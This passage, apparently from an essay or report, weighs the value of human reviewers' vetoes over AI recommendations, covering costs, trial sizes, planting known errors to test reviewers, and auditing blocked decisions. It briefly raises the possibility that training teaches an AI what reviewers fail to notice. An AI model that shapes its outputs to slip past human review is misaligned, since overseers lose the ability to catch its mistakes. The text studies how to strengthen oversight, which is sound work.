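The veto is worth more than three times what it costs, even though the reviewers miss nine disasters in ten. In most years it would seem to achieve nothing, and abolishing it would slightly improve the company's accuracy. Its value depends heavily on what other safeguards exist. If an automated check stopped 90% of the disasters first, and the reviewers caught a tenth of the rest, they would prevent an average loss of only £200,000 a year, which is less than they cost.

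A veto can also work without anyone using it. Employees seldom propose what they know their boss will refuse, and developers may likewise design an AI to avoid recommendations that reviewers would reject. A low override rate could therefore mean that human control is strong, but it could also mean that the AI is very accurate, that reviewers have stopped reading the recommendations, or that training has taught the AI what reviewers fail to notice.

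An organisation also cannot easily compare how many disasters happen with and without a veto. If a veto halved disasters from two per 100,000 decisions to one, a trial would need about 2.4 million decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 70 disasters would happen during the trial.

A more practical test, recommended by Mitchell and colleagues, is to plant known mistakes in an AI's output and record whether reviewers catch them. In the example above, the veto is worth keeping if reviewers catch more than 3% of the disasters. If the company planted 50 dangerous errors and reviewers caught five, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 22%, just enough to suggest keeping the veto. The planted errors would have to resemble real dangers, and the company would have to make sure that none took effect. Frequent tests might also keep reviewers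 more alert than they would be for a disaster that comes once a year, so the catch rate for real disasters could be lower.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers take longer over complicated cases, ask for more evidence when the stakes rise, and override less as they tire. This is surveillance of staff, and people who know their employer is timing them can leave a case open for longer. A fall in overrides is also hard to interpret by itself, because the AI may have improved. If reviewers are catching fewer planted errors as well, inattention is the more likely explanation.

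The vetoes that people do use also need checking. An organisation could ask independent experts to judge blocked recommendations alongside similar ones that went through, without telling them which were which. For harmless decisions, it could let a random half of the blocked recommendations take effect and compare the results. If the experts find that most vetoes stopped sound decisions, only the few that prevented serious harm can justify keeping the veto, and the organisation's records should identify them.
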